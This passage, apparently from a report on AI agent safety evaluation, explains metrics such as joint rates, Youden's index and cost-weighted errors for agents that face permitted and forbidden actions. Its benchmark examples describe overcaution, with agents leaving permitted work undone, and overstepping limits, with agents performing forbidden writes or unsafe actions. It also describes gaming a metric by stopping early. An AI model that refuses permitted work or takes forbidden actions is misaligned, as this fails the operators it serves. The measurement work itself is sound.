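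If an agent never reaches a risky step, such as sending an email, Baek and colleagues mark the safety requirement for that step "not applicable" and report how often this happens. When Korea ran model C on Korea's own scenarios, 19.1% of the safety requirements were marked this way. The fully safe rate leaves out ten of the 60 runs, but the joint rate includes all 60, so an agent can't raise its joint rate by stopping early.

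The joint rate is strict because one missed detail fails the whole run. In Singapore's runs, model B met 91.3% of the individual requirements for correctness but got everything right in only 58.3% of the runs. The rate also depends on the test environment. When Korea ran Singapore's scenarios with its own software, model B's joint rate was 35.0%.

SudoBench's pass rate is also a joint rate, but it combines two runs, one on the permitted request and one on the forbidden one. It measures whether the agent can tell the requests apart, while the institutes' rate measures whether it can finish a permitted job without breaking a rule.

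### Permitted completion minus violations

Testers who want a single number can subtract the violation rate on forbidden requests from the completion rate on permitted ones. Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests with the same formula, called Youden's index. The table applies it to the writes at the refund desk.

| Agent | Permitted writes made | Forbidden writes made | Difference | Geometric mean |
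|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

B and C both score zero, and any agent that ignores the difference between permitted and forbidden requests would also average zero. Adding more forbidden requests raised B's success rate, but it doesn't raise B's score here because each rate has its own denominator.

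The last column is the geometric mean of permitted completion and the share of forbidden requests that the agent declined. The combined scores that Asif and colleagues publish match this formula. Like the difference, the geometric mean gives zero to B and C, but it gives 0.5 to an agent that decides by tossing a coin, while the difference gives that agent zero.

On matched pairs, the difference is closely related to the share of pairs passed:

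pairs passed = permitted completion − violation rate + share of pairs with only the forbidden action

In SudoBench with the authorization facts, completion was 62.9%, the violation rate was 14.4%, and models did only the forbidden action in 0.9% of pairs. Subtracting the violation rate from completion and adding the 0.9% gives 49.4%. Apart from rounding, this matches the reported 49.3% of pairs in which models did only the permitted action. When models rarely do only the forbidden action, that share is almost the same as completion minus the violation rate.

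The difference alone doesn't show whether an agent is cautious or reckless. In the *AgentBoundary* results, Kimi K3 scores 58.2 points on this measure and uncensored Qwen scores 56.6. But Kimi left 41% of the permitted tasks undone and rarely did anything forbidden, while Qwen left only 10% undone and acted unsafely in a third of the forbidden tasks.

### When the two errors have different costs

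The difference score treats a missed permitted action and a forbidden action as equally bad, but an operator seldom would. Paying a $20 refund two days late is a small loss, while deleting the wrong customer database may be a disaster that an operator might accept a lot of unfinished work to avoid. On this view, a test that counts only violations measures what matters most.

But counting only violations amounts to assuming that unfinished work costs nothing. If that isn't what the operator believes, it is better to state the costs. Suppose a forbidden write costs c times as much as a missed permitted one:

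total cost = missed permitted writes + c × forbidden writes

Suppose one forbidden write counts as much as c missed permitted writes. Agent A missed 2 permitted writes and made 1 forbidden one, so its weighted error is 2 + c. D missed 10 and made no forbidden writes, so its weighted error is 10. A is better if c is below 8, and D is better if c is above 8. B also made no forbidden writes but missed 20 permitted ones, so it is always worse than D. Even an operator who would accept no violations therefore has a reason to measure permitted work, because D and B have the same violation rate.

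The calculation also depends on the share of customers' requests that are permitted. The test contains equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests, but suppose that 950 of every 1,000 real write requests are permitted. At the rates in the test, A would miss 95 of these and make 2.5 forbidden writes, while D would miss 475. D would be the better choice only if a forbidden write were more than 152 times as harmful as a missed permitted one. One violation in 20 opportunities gives only a rough estimate of A's violation rate, so the shop should repeat the calculation with the upper bound on that rate.

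When the cost of a harm is hard to estimate, an operator can instead limit the rate of unsafe actions. *AgentBoundary* does this in its formal objective, which is to complete as much permitted work as possible while keeping that rate at or below a chosen level. Based on the observed rates, the shop would choose A with a limit of 5% and D with a limit of zero. The limit may also differ by tool, since a wrong cancellation is usually easier to reverse than a wrong payment.

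The operator should set the error weights or limits before the test. Kimi K3 and uncensored Qwen are almost tied if the two errors have equal weight, but if taking a forbidden action counts five times as much as missing a permitted one, Kimi's weighted error total is only a quarter of Qwen's. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could present the models as nearly equal or Kimi as much better.
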